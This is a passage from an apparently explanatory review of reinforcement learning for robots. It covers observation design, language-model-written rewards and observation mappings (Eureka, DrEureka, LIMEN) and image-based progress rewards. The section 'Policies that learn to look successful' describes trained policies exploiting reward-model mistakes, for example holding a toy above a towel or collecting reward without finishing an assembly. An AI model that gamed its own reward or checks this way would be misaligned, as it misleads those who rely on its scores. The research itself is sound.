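The stricter standard is useful when the reward might change. *Reward Prediction for Representation Learning and Reward Shaping*, by Hlynsson and Wiskott, gives the example of a three-by-three grid where an agent earns a reward for reaching the right-hand column. Moving right is always best, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge the whole grid into one state. That abstraction is useless if the reward moves to the middle column. An abstraction that keeps enough information to predict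 the reward has a separate state for each column and works for both tasks. A search that keeps rewriting the reward could therefore discard information that a later reward requires if it fits the observation too closely to the current best policy.

### What happens without the hand-made observations

The complete simulator state aliases nothing, which is one argument for giving the policy all of it. Park and colleagues tested this on three Isaac Gym tasks: a robot hand turning an object (AllegroHand), a humanoid running, and Anymal. They first trained policies with all the usual hand-made choices, then removed one choice at a time and trained again. For the observations, removal meant giving the policy the whole raw simulator state. They scored every policy in an environment with no shaping.

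| What they removed | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Shaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |

The humanoid kept about 69 per cent of its score without the shaped reward, but scored nothing without the shaped observations. With raw observations, the hand lost 95 per cent of its score, and Anymal did almost as badly as it did without its shaped reward. The raw state should contain what the policies needed, so good policies were probably still possible, but training did not find them.

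The experiment cannot show which operation mattered, because switching to the raw state adds unneeded variables and also undoes the changes of frame and the scaling. Perhaps scaling alone would have restored the humanoid's performance. Park and colleagues also don't report the number of runs or the spread between them, so small differences in the table, such as −45 against −43, may be noise. And because they removed each choice from an otherwise finished design, the results don't show how much good observations would help when the reward is still poor.

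### Which sensors matter for walking

Yu and colleagues examined individual inputs to a simulated four-legged A1 robot that they trained to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Its inputs were nine types of measurement, with 64 numbers in total. Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that moves all the inputs from zero to their actual values in 25 steps and calculates how much each contributes to the change in the robot's actions.

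Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80 per cent of the importance. All four types are in the Anymal code. Policies trained on these four alone achieved 94.7 per cent of the performance of policies with all nine at getting up, 99.1 per cent at trotting and 93.7 per cent at bounding. With only the other five types, the trotting and bounding robots reached 11.7 and 5.9 per cent of the forward speed.

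In the first of these comparisons, the policies with fewer inputs may have succeeded partly because they started training from carefully chosen poses. The policies with all nine types of input started from random ones.

The importance scores also measure a trained network's use of each input, which depends on the other inputs it receives. Foot contact scored low, but the policies for trotting and bounding also received the phase, which largely indicates when the feet should touch the ground. When Yu and colleagues included the phase in the ranking, it accounted for 28 per cent of the importance in trotting and 38 per cent in bounding, more than any sensor. They acknowledge that contact might matter more on soft or muddy ground.

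*Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) tested inputs more directly by training with and without them, ten times each, on four standard simulated tasks, three of which involve moving forward on legs. Adding the torso's height and linear velocity to readings from joint sensors and a torso motion sensor clearly sped up learning on the legged tasks. Adding contact sensors on the feet made little difference, even though some conventional walking controllers depend on them. Switching between joint angles and the position of each body part also had little effect. Adding the previous observation and action helped slightly, mainly when the policy had only raw sensor readings.

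The two studies used different robots and methods, but both found that the body's velocity is important and foot contact is not. However, both were done in simulation on firm ground. Yu and colleagues also tried bumps of up to three centimetres. A physical robot has no simple sensor for its linear velocity and has to estimate it, for example from its leg movements and acceleration.

### Inputs that get in the way

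Extra inputs can slow learning even when they are accurate. When Kim and Ha gave a one-legged hopping robot its distance along the track as an input, it learned much more slowly. Adding random numbers, a clock or a frame counter had no noticeable effect.

They suspect that a harmful input must be deceptive enough to dominate early learning but irrelevant in the long run. Distance along the track fits this description. It increases whenever the robot is doing well, so a network could easily associate it with high returns. But it contains no information about how to make the next hop. Random numbers are unrelated to the return, and the network can learn to ignore them.

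Raw inputs cause a similar problem when a robot learns a reward from people. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person demonstrating how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. A robot that learns from the raw state could conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths, since both fit the demonstration. The more variables there are, the more such explanations fit, and the more data the robot needs to rule out the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues have people teach the relevant feature first, by moving the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance.

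Kim and Ha automated the choice of inputs. Their algorithm starts with the raw sensors and adds a randomly chosen group of related variables, such as the torso's velocity. It trains a policy for 200,000 steps and keeps the group only if the score improves. Whenever it keeps a group, it tests each input and removes any that the policy does better without.

The obvious test is to replace an input with random values and see whether the score falls. But a policy can come to depend on a harmful input, so that taking it away makes matters worse. Kim and Ha therefore train a separate policy for the test with dropout, which switches off a random share of the inputs during training so that the policy can't rely too heavily on any of them. Their results for the hopping robot show why this is necessary:

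| Share of inputs switched off | Normal score | Score with distance randomized | Score with forward velocity randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,685 | 983 | 684 |
| 10% | 1,051 | 1,451 | 529 |

Distance looks essential with 1 per cent dropout, but with 10 per cent the score rises when distance is random, so the algorithm correctly removes it. Forward velocity looks essential in both cases.

In ten searches per task, the algorithm added the torso's velocity nine times for the one-legged robot and ten times for a two-legged one, but added the torso's position only once for each. This suggests that most of the benefit Kim and Ha got from adding height and velocity together came from velocity.

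Learning with the chosen inputs was at least as fast as with the benchmark's standard inputs on every task except HalfCheetah, a running robot that rarely loses its balance. Kim and Ha think this task works best with few inputs, whereas their algorithm tends to add too many. Shortening the training runs for each candidate saves computation, but when the runs were shorter than 100,000 steps, the algorithm chose inputs that made learning much slower.

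### Learned features and written programs

Selecting inputs cannot produce an offset or a change of frame that is not already among the available inputs. One way to create new features automatically is to train a network to compress the raw observation into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*.

Hlynsson and Wiskott did this for small grid worlds with a single goal. They let an agent move at random, then trained a network to predict discounted future reward from an image. They used the output of one of the network's middle layers as the policy's input, and both PPO and a second algorithm learned faster with it. They also used the network's prediction as a potential for reward shaping, which helped in the largest of their grid worlds. However, because the reward is sparse, the network can learn only if random movement sometimes reaches the goal.

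The other way is to have a language model write the observation mapping as a program. Jaswal and colleagues, who search for such programs and rewards together, point out that a program can redefine the inputs before training begins, whereas an embedding reworks a fixed set of inputs. An engineer can also read a program and see that a feature is, say, the distance from hand to target, while the numbers in an embedding are unlabeled. Each of their programs can produce up to 512 features, and the system test-runs each program before using it in training.

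Existing reward-search methods need little change to write observation-mapping programs. When Park and colleagues used Eureka to design the observations for Anymal, the resulting policy scored 0.967, compared with 0.973 for the human design. The rest of the environment, including the reward, was designed by hand.

*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the raw state and adds computed features to it. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and of every state variable, then writes a function that computes these features and an additional reward based on them. As in Eureka, it then revises its code in response to training results.

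For a robot that swims by bending its body, GPT-4 proposed three kinds of input in all four searches: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the angles between neighbouring segments, and the kinetic energy. In three of the searches, it also proposed the distance travelled.

Wang and colleagues tested the features and the additional reward separately. The table gives average success rates over five training runs:

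| Task | Neither | Features only | Additional reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a block to a target | 7% | 78% | 6% | 91% |
| Hand opens a door | 53% | 46% | 63% | 88% |
| Hand uses a hammer | 28% | 22% | 29% | 53% |
| Four-legged robot crosses an open maze | 0% | 0% | 15% | 17% |

In the pushing task, the additional reward did not help unless the policy also received the features as input. Eureka, which changed only the reward, also stayed at 7 per cent on this task. In the maze, the features did not help without the additional reward. The slightly lower scores for features alone on the door and hammer tasks are probably noise, since results on the door varied by about 45 percentage points between runs.

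The features add no new information, because the program computes them from variables the policy already receives, but they can make that information easier to use. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of smoothness, which they measure with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in output for a given change in input. A function with a low constant has no sudden jumps, so it is easier for a network to learn. In one maze, the raw state was the coordinates of the robot and the target, and the language model added the distance between them. The learned values became noticeably smoother after only 500 training steps. This example is very favourable, because the reward was minus that distance, so the new feature gave the network the reward almost directly.

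Wang and colleagues also send GPT-4 the Lipschitz constant between each feature and the reward, and tell it to examine features with very large constants. The constant is a flawed measure of a feature's quality, because multiplying the feature by ten makes its constant ten times smaller without adding any information. Their proof that a lower constant helps avoids this problem by considering only mappings that rearrange the existing data points, which the generated features generally don't do. Leaving the constants out of the feedback made little difference on three of five movement tasks but lowered scores by about a quarter on the other two.

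*LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) applied a similar search to teams of simulated particles, which are much simpler than robots. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. With a version of PPO for teams, they covered 24 per cent of the landmarks using the standard observations and reward, 32 per cent with an evolved reward, and 74.7 per cent with evolved observations. Evolving both also gave 74.7 per cent. The language model's initial observations gave only 29.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from revising them in response to training results. With another learning algorithm, evolved observations and an evolved reward each gave about 34 per cent, and combining them gave 48 per cent.

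The published code comes from a second task, with two agents. The first version calculated each agent's distance to the three landmarks and to its partner. The evolved version picks out one landmark as the agent's target by matching colours, then calculates the distance and direction to it and how far inside the success radius the agent is. It adds similar measurements for the partner, which it takes from the partner's own observation:

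`partner_obs = obs.roll(shifts=1, dims=1)`

Wei and colleagues give the program the observations of all agents, so their mapping can supply an agent with facts it could not perceive alone. Their gains may therefore come partly from extra information, unlike those of Wang and colleagues. Physical robots would need a radio link to use the same program. A search run in a simulator can select such inputs, or variables like the exact friction under a foot, because they raise the success measure whether or not a physical robot could obtain them.

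## Rewards for physical robots: transfer from simulation and progress judged from images

Generated rewards and generated observation mappings both read simulator variables, but the reward is needed only during training, while the observation mapping must run whenever the policy does. If training takes place in a simulator, the reward code can use the exact friction under a foot, because it doesn't have to run on the physical robot. If the observation mapping reads that friction, the policy will lack one of its inputs on the physical robot.

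In robotics, *privileged information* means simulator variables that a physical robot cannot measure. For example, the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, can measure its joint angles but not the position of a cube in its palm. When a robot trains in the real world, its reward can't use privileged information either.

### Teachers, students and better-informed critics

One way to use privileged information is to train two policies. The *teacher* learns in the simulator with privileged information among its inputs. The *student* receives only what the robot's sensors would measure and learns to output the same actions as the teacher. Only the student is then used on the robot.

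The teacher policy for a walking robot might receive the ground's friction as input and learn to take shorter steps on ice. The student policy doesn't receive the friction, but the robot's joints move differently when a foot slips. From a history of recent sensor readings, the student can learn to recognize ice and shorten its steps too.

A student policy can copy only the teacher decisions that are predictable from the student's own inputs. In the example of the gripper on a rail with a barrier, the teacher might receive the barrier's position while the student receives only the offset to the target. At an offset of +2, the teacher then slides or lifts depending on where the barrier is, so the student learns a mixture of the two. The teacher also never has to search for the barrier by touch, so the student cannot learn to do this by copying it.

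The other way is to give the privileged information to the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. PPO uses these predictions to judge whether an action led to a higher return than expected. Since the robot doesn't need the critic after training, the critic can read the full simulator state while the policy reads only sensor data. If the cube is already slipping, a critic that receives its position will predict a low return, so the next action isn't penalized for the drop. The policy learns from its own attempts, so it can learn to feel for an object, but it has to work with limited inputs from the start. A better-informed critic might also have helped on Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, where they suspected that the network predicting returns could not infer the potential from a small view.

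### DrEureka: generating the simulator's variations

Neither method helps if the simulator's physics is wrong. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths. Someone has to choose the ranges for these values. The policy may fail in the real world if the ranges are too narrow, but ranges that are too wide include conditions in which it can't learn.

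Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, automated this choice along with the reward. They began with Eureka's reward search but changed its prompt to tell GPT-4 to include terms for safe and smooth movement. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search otherwise tends to favour rewards that don't penalize this. Adding penalties afterwards would have been riskier, because a penalty that is too large can make a robot overly cautious.

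DrEureka then takes the policy trained on the best reward and changes one physical parameter at a time, recording the lowest and highest values at which the policy still works. GPT-4 uses these ranges to choose which parameters to vary and by how much. For the bounciness of surfaces, it chose the lower half of the range, on the grounds that the task didn't involve bouncing. GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of variations, and Ma and colleagues trained policies on each and tested them all on hardware.

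DrEureka's main test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. The robot ran a student policy trained by a privileged teacher. This arrangement and the observations came from earlier code, so DrEureka automated only part of the interface.

| Reward | Simulator variations | Speed on the track (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |
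| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | The full measured ranges | 1.43 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Random choices within the measured ranges | 0.98 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4, without the measured ranges | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | GPT-4, with the measured ranges | 1.66 on average, 1.83 for the best set |

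The second row is plain Eureka, whose policy could not walk on the physical robot. Comparing it with the third row suggests that the safety instructions made the largest difference, although each row uses only one generated reward. With human-chosen variations, GPT-4's reward did about as well as the human one (1.35 against 1.32), so most of the remaining gain seems to come from better variations. Speeds varied by up to 0.45 between trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The average of 1.66 is fairer than the best result, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best set of variations only by trying all 16 on the robot.

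Those trials carry a risk. When GPT-4 did not receive the measured ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. DrEureka has no way to predict from simulation which policies will work.

In a second test, the LEAP hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube without vision. With the human design, it turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and held it for the full 20 seconds. With DrEureka's policies, it turned the cube by 4.67 radians on average and 9.39 at best, but dropped it after an average of 16 seconds.

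Ma and colleagues also had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no human design existed. Although the simulator could not properly model a soft, bouncy ball, the physical robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a strap to catch it. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes.

### Writing the success test as well

DrEureka still needs a person to supply the success measure. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the success measure as well. A user of their system, ARCHIE, describes the task and what counts as success or failure. GPT-4 turns the description into shaping terms, a success test and, where needed, a failure test that ends the episode early.

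ARCHIE doesn't search over rewards. It relies instead on a fixed formula that makes success worth far more than anything else:

success reward = 10 × T × max(B, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and B is the sum of the positive shaping terms at that step. The robot described earlier hovered near a button because a bonus of 0.1 per step was worth more than the single reward of 1 for pressing it. With ARCHIE's episodes of 1,000 steps, pressing the button would earn 10,000, whereas hovering forever would earn only 10 at its discount of 0.99.

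The formula is not potential-based, so it doesn't preserve the best policy in every respect. It does discourage loitering, as long as the positive terms peak when the robot succeeds. But it also makes errors in the success test more harmful. If GPT-4's code wrongly accepts a block that is only near its target, the robot gets the full 10,000 for leaving it there.

Turcato and colleagues tested ARCHIE on ten simulated tasks for YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot. The tasks included pushing, picking, insertion and two-handed work. Agents trained with ARCHIE learned all ten, most with high success rates, while agents trained with a hand-written reward based only on distances learned just a few. The distance-only reward is a weak baseline, and they did not compare ARCHIE with a full reward search.

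Turcato and colleagues also demonstrated some of the tasks on a physical YuMi, but they give no success rates. The robot's controller followed trajectories that the policy had produced in simulation. This avoids the problem of privileged information because the policy doesn't need live measurements. However, the robot can't react if an object slips. ARCHIE uses a camera beforehand to find the objects and place matching models in the simulator.

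### Learning to judge progress from video

All these methods need a simulator that contains the task. Folding a towel is hard to simulate, and a physical robot has no sensor for how well it has folded one. A person can judge it at a glance, though, and so perhaps can a model trained on video. If so, a robot could practise on the real towel, with no simulator to build and no physics to get wrong. The same model could also score many tasks, because the user only has to change the instruction. This is the main attraction of rewards based on images. (A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also comment on a trained policy to help revise reward code, but here its score is itself the reward.)

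Training such a model requires images labelled with progress. The easiest way to label them is by their position in a video that shows a successful attempt from start to finish, so the frame halfway through gets a label of 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video in a collection drawn from 24 datasets of robots and people. They then trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to output the label as text when given a frame and the task description.

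A model trained only on successful attempts may learn that progress always goes up. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by playing part of a video backwards. For example, a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might be cut after frame 60, with the last 20 frames then played in reverse. The robot appears to drop the cup, and the progress labels rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.4. ReWiND also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and labels every frame 0. Only the first frame gets a position marker, because the model could otherwise predict progress by counting frames.

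In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score each completed attempt from 1 to 5. They created examples of failure from videos of successful attempts by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

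Learned rewards seem to work better when they score a robot's progress than when they score only whether it succeeded. In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, robots trained on progress scores did nearly as well as robots trained on the simulator's true success signal, while robots trained on learned yes-or-no scores did considerably worse.

Time is an imperfect label, however, because it keeps increasing even if the robot in the video pauses. Wu and colleagues report that their model's scores differed from the time labels by 0.30 on average. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven levels, a model that always output 0.5 would have a slightly lower average error, 0.27, but it would be useless as a reward because its score would never change. Training depends more on whether the scores put states in the right order. On attempts by a simulated robot, their model ordered 80 per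 cent of pairs correctly.

### Turning progress into a reward

A progress score p works naturally as a potential. A step from image o to image o′ then earns

γp(o′) − p(o)

With a discount of 0.99, the reward is 0.095 when estimated progress rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and -0.104 when it falls back to 0.4. Because these rewards telescope, the robot can't gain net reward by repeating this loop, even if the model misjudges both images.

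But this reward only guides learning, and the task's own reward has to come from elsewhere. If the final score isn't set to zero when the episode ends, the return depends on the model's score for how complete the task looks in the last image, so that score is being used to judge success.

*Large Reward Models* and *ReWiND* use the progress score itself as the reward instead of this difference, so a robot that stays at 0.8 receives 0.8 again at every step. When the robot succeeds, ReWiND adds a bonus and ends the episode. For success to be worthwhile, the bonus has to exceed the reward the robot could collect by staying at a high score.

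*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward directly. Its hybrid method measures progress with code instead of images. GPT-4o divides a task into subtasks and writes a function that computes overall progress from the simulator state. The method uses this function as a potential and adds a bonus for success. The policy also receives the current subtask as input, much as it would with a reward machine.

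When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the progress score directly as the reward, success rose and then fell while the reward per episode kept growing, because the policies were learning to collect reward for progress without finishing the task. With the potential-based version, success stayed high, reaching nearly 100 per cent on tasks such as lifting a peg upright. The experiments used only simulated arms, but the problem should be at least as serious when progress is judged from images, because those scores are less accurate.

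Wu and colleagues also tried a reward that compares two frames and gives +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. Unlike a difference in progress, this reward ignores the size of the change. Ten small advances followed by one large setback add up to 10 − 1 = 9, before discounting, even if the robot ends up where it started.

Comparisons can also produce scores with meaningful sizes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had a language model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of attempts by a simulated four-legged Go2. The model read lists of states instead of looking at images, which show little about exact speeds. It ranked each pair separately for how well the robot followed the commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. A network then learned a score for each criterion that agreed with these rankings. If two attempts have total scores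 of A and B, the predicted probability that the first is better is

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

which is 73 per cent for totals of 3 and 2. The weighted sum of the three scores, σ, provides the only reward: σ(s′) − σ(s) for each step. This has no γ, so it isn't quite potential-based. It can be split into two parts:

σ(s′) − σ(s) = [γσ(s′) − σ(s)] + (1 − γ)σ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based. Apart from effects at the end of an episode, the best policy is therefore the same as if the robot received the score at every step. Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the robot with the difference led to much faster learning and better final results than rewarding it with the score.

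Separate rankings agreed with an expert's reward 88 per cent of the time for velocity, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness. A single overall ranking agreed 63 per cent of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable because it was measured against the expert's whole reward. On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the resulting policies followed commands about as well as those trained on the expert's reward, or better. A person still chose the weights and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. Chen and colleagues did not test on a physical Go2, which would have to estimate some of these states, including its own velocity.

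### Results on physical robots

All three image-based systems have improved policies for physical arms. The table shows success rates before and after training on each system's scores, and the result of an alternative.

| Arm and task | Before | After | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Luo and colleagues: two Koch arms, average of five tasks | 12% | 68% | 10% with an earlier image-based reward |
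| Lee and colleagues: WidowX, toy monkey onto towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human scores |
| Lee and colleagues: WidowX, pull drawer open | 10% | 80% | 90% with human scores |
| Wu and colleagues: toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 57% | 45% with the untrained model |
| Wu and colleagues: can onto cube | 43% | 55% | 32% with the untrained model |
| Wu and colleagues: open drawer | 47% | 62% | 18% with the untrained model |
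| Wu and colleagues: tissue out of box | 8% | 88% | 95% with the untrained model |

ReWiND achieved its gains after about an hour of practice. Two of the five tasks, including folding a towel, resembled the training tasks. The other three involved a cluttered scene, a new arrangement of objects and an unfamiliar instruction. On eight unfamiliar tasks in simulation, ReWiND had a typical success rate of 79 per cent, about twice that of the best alternative. The success rates of policies trained only on a reward for success stayed near zero.

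All of these robots started with policies trained on demonstrations, and the image scores helped to refine those policies. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that ReWiND did not help when the initial policy confidently did the wrong task.

Wu and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on physical robots either. For each task, the robot made 60 attempts, and the model scored selected frames. The researchers duplicated the best attempts, cut others off shortly after their highest score and discarded the poor ones, then trained the policy to imitate what was left. They used PPO only in simulation, where success rose from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent. Training with the simulator's own reward gave 60.7 per cent. They trained one policy per reward, so the three-point gain could be due to chance. The hardware results, from 60 trials per task, are more convincing.

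Lee and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, too few to measure the gap to human scores precisely. But both tasks showed a clear benefit, and their model did better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model that led to success rates of 10 and 45 per cent.

### Cost and unfamiliar scenes

A large vision-language model takes much longer to produce a reward than reward code, which runs almost instantly. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds per progress query on one graphics card. They trained a simulated robot for 768,000 steps, querying the model every ten steps and reusing the last score in between. Run one after another, these queries would take almost eight hours. Comparing two frames took about seven seconds because the model generated its reasoning first, so at the same query rate the comparisons would take more than six days.

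This much computation is manageable for refining one policy but makes reward search impractical. At one query every ten steps, the 1.35 billion steps that Jaswal and colleagues allowed for one task would take a graphics card about a year and a half. Scoring each attempt only once, as Lee and colleagues do, takes far less computation but gives the robot no guidance during the attempt.

Accuracy on unfamiliar scenes is harder to improve with more computing power. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.28 points on one dataset and 1.37 on another. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest overall error, at 0.67, but its error was 1.39 on a dataset with a two-armed robot. The general models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

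ReWiND's scores depended heavily on demonstrations from the robot's own workspace. Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and got 0.82 with these demonstrations and 0.18 without them. Even with them, the model gave a poor score to a successful attempt at scrubbing a plate, probably because the camera did not show the sponge clearly and the large public dataset used in training contained no two-armed robots.

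Results also depend on who runs the comparison. When Wu and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' model to score progress during a simulated attempt, the success rate fell slightly, from 55.6 to 53.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues had trained the model to score finished attempts, not attempts in progress.

### Policies that learn to look successful

An image model can score an attempt too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show an attempt in which the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5. When they asked the model to describe the video, it correctly listed the objects on the table but then described a grasp and a pull that had not happened. It gave only 2 out of 5 to another robot that did open the drawer. It also gave full marks for holding the toy monkey above the towel without putting it down.

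If the model undervalues a success, the robot learns more slowly. Overvaluing a failure is more dangerous, because training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose that, in a test on recorded videos, a model wrongly accepts only 2 per cent of failed attempts, and in all of them the robot was holding the toy above the towel. A policy trained on the model's scores can learn to hold the toy there every time, and then the model is wrong about every attempt.

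*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge whether a robot had completed an assembly task with a nut. The model often classified the task as complete before it was, and a policy trained only on its judgements collected a lot of reward without ever completing the task.

Policies don't always learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' simulated experiments, models that were more accurate on recorded attempts generally led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Wu and colleagues found that their progress scores agreed better with the simulator after training than before, whereas agreement would be expected to fall if the policy were exploiting the model's mistakes. However, both teams started from policies that could already do part of the task, and Wu and colleagues trained for only 30 rounds of updates. A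 policy that trains for longer, or from scratch, has more opportunity to find these mistakes.

ReWiND limits the problem by having a person decide when the robot has succeeded. That person already has to reset the scene after each attempt, so this adds little work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered declaring success automatically once the progress score passed a threshold, but the range of scores varies too much between unfamiliar tasks for this to work.

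## Rewards, observations or both: what holds learning back

A policy that fails to learn may have a poor reward, inputs it cannot use, or both. Two studies had a language model write both the reward and the observation mapping, and their results appear to conflict. In 2024, Park and colleagues found that a search that did well on either part alone failed when it had to design both. In 2026, Jaswal and colleagues found that every approach except searching for both failed badly on at least one task.

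### Eureka on more than the reward

Park and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-4 on the four-legged robot Anymal, using the usual five rounds of 16 candidates. Eureka redesigned one or more parts of the environment and left the rest as humans had designed them. The score was exp(−distance), where distance is how far the robot's motion is from the commanded speed. A constant distance of 0.03 gives a score of 0.97, and one of 1.63 gives 0.196.

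| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully human design) | 0.973 |
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions (how the policy's outputs become motor commands) | 0.982 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| All three | No working code |

Park and colleagues report one number per row and no measure of spread, so the differences among the first four rows may be noise. The drops in the next two rows are too large to dismiss, although they come from a single robot.

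Part of the explanation may be that a candidate is less likely to have both a good reward and a good observation mapping than a good reward alone. If one in ten of GPT-4's reward functions is good and, independently, one in ten of its observation mappings is good, a round of 16 candidates has an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one good reward, but only a 15 per cent chance of containing a good reward paired with a good mapping. It is also unclear from a failed pair's score which half was at fault, so GPT-4 may rewrite the half that worked.

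### Why improving one part at a time can get stuck

An alternative is to settle one part of the design before moving on to the next. Park and colleagues tested this without a language model on three Isaac Gym tasks. For each part, they either included the human design or left it out. A task had up to six such parts (the reward, observations, actions, starting states, goals and early termination), and so up to 64 versions. They scored policies trained in these versions on the same unshaped test environment.

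They then simulated an engineer who picks the better setting of one switch, moves to the next, and repeats this until no single change helps. This procedure is called hill climbing, and a version where it stops short of the best one is a local optimum. A made-up example with two switches shows how it happens:

| | Raw observations | Designed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 10 | 5 |
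| Shaped reward | 5 | 90 |

An engineer who starts with a score of 10 and tries changing the reward and the observations separately sees the score fall to 5 each time, and stops. Changing both at once would raise it to 90.

All three tasks had several local optima, which differed by two to four switches. Even the complete human design was not always a local optimum, since the simulated robot hand scored far higher when trained on a single goal. Park and colleagues conclude that automatic methods should consider all the parts together, although their own attempt to do so had failed.

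The analysis is limited because it used only two settings for each part, whereas a language model can write many versions of a reward, some of which might avoid the dip. Training noise can also create false peaks, because an unlucky run makes a good change look harmful.

### How LIMEN searches for both

Jaswal and colleagues call their system LIMEN. They released it in May 2026, for presentation at the Reinforcement Learning Conference that August. Each candidate is a pair of Python functions, `get_observation(state)` and `compute_reward(state, action, next_state)`. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the first pair from a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables. LIMEN then repeats the following steps 30 times:

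1. It picks an earlier pair, the parent, from an archive.
2. The language model writes a changed version of the parent.
3. LIMEN checks that the code runs and that its outputs have the right shape.
4. It trains three policies from scratch with PPO and averages their success rates. On the grid tasks, a short training run first weeds out candidates that almost never succeed.
5. It adds the pair to the archive.

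The archive uses MAP-Elites, which sorts pairs into a table of cells by the number of observation features (1 to 50, 51 to 100, and so on) and the length of the reward program, and keeps the best pair in each cell. A pair with 10 features and a short reward therefore doesn't compete with one that has 200 features and a long reward. A simple design with a modest score can stay in the archive and become a parent later, which gives the search a way out of a local optimum. Eureka lacks this protection because it revises only the best candidate of the last round.

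In 70 per cent of cases, LIMEN draws the parent from the whole archive, with each pair's chance proportional to its success rate. If three pairs had success rates of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, it would choose the first pair in 60 per cent of these draws. In the other 30 per cent of cases, it draws at random from one of several parts of the archive, called islands, which develop separately and occasionally exchange their best pairs.

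The prompt contains the parent's code and scores, the best programs so far, a few programs from other cells, and recent failures with their error messages. It also includes advice that depends on the parent's success rate. The advice is to redesign the observations or the reward if the parent had no successes, to make targeted improvements if its success rate was between 60 and 90 per cent, and to simplify if it was above 90 per cent.

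It is unclear how much the archive contributes, because Jaswal and colleagues did not test LIMEN without it. After 30 candidates, the archive typically had 15 to 20 filled cells, so each had received at most about two candidates on average, and few designs had faced any competition.

### Results on five tasks

Three of the tasks take place on a grid. In the easy one, the agent picks up a particular object. In the medium one, it places a yellow pyramid next to a green square. The hard one has four rooms on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent must find a blue pyramid and pick it up, which turns it into a green ball, then put the ball down next to a yellow hexagon.

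The other two tasks use simulated robots. In one, the Panda arm follows a moving target. In the other, a four-legged Go1 receives a sideways push of 150 to 400 newtons every 75 steps. It succeeds if it stays on its feet for all 500 steps and remains, on average, within ten centimetres of its starting point.

Jaswal and colleagues compared the joint search with two narrower ones that had the same budget. The reward-only search kept the default observations, and the observation-only search kept the sparse reward. A fourth condition used both defaults and no search. They then retrained the best interface from each search ten times:

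| Task | Joint search | Observations only | Reward only | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grid | 99% | 100% | 90%? | 55%? |
| Medium grid | 99% | 99% | 19% | 9% |
| Hard grid | 85% | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| Panda arm | 45% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
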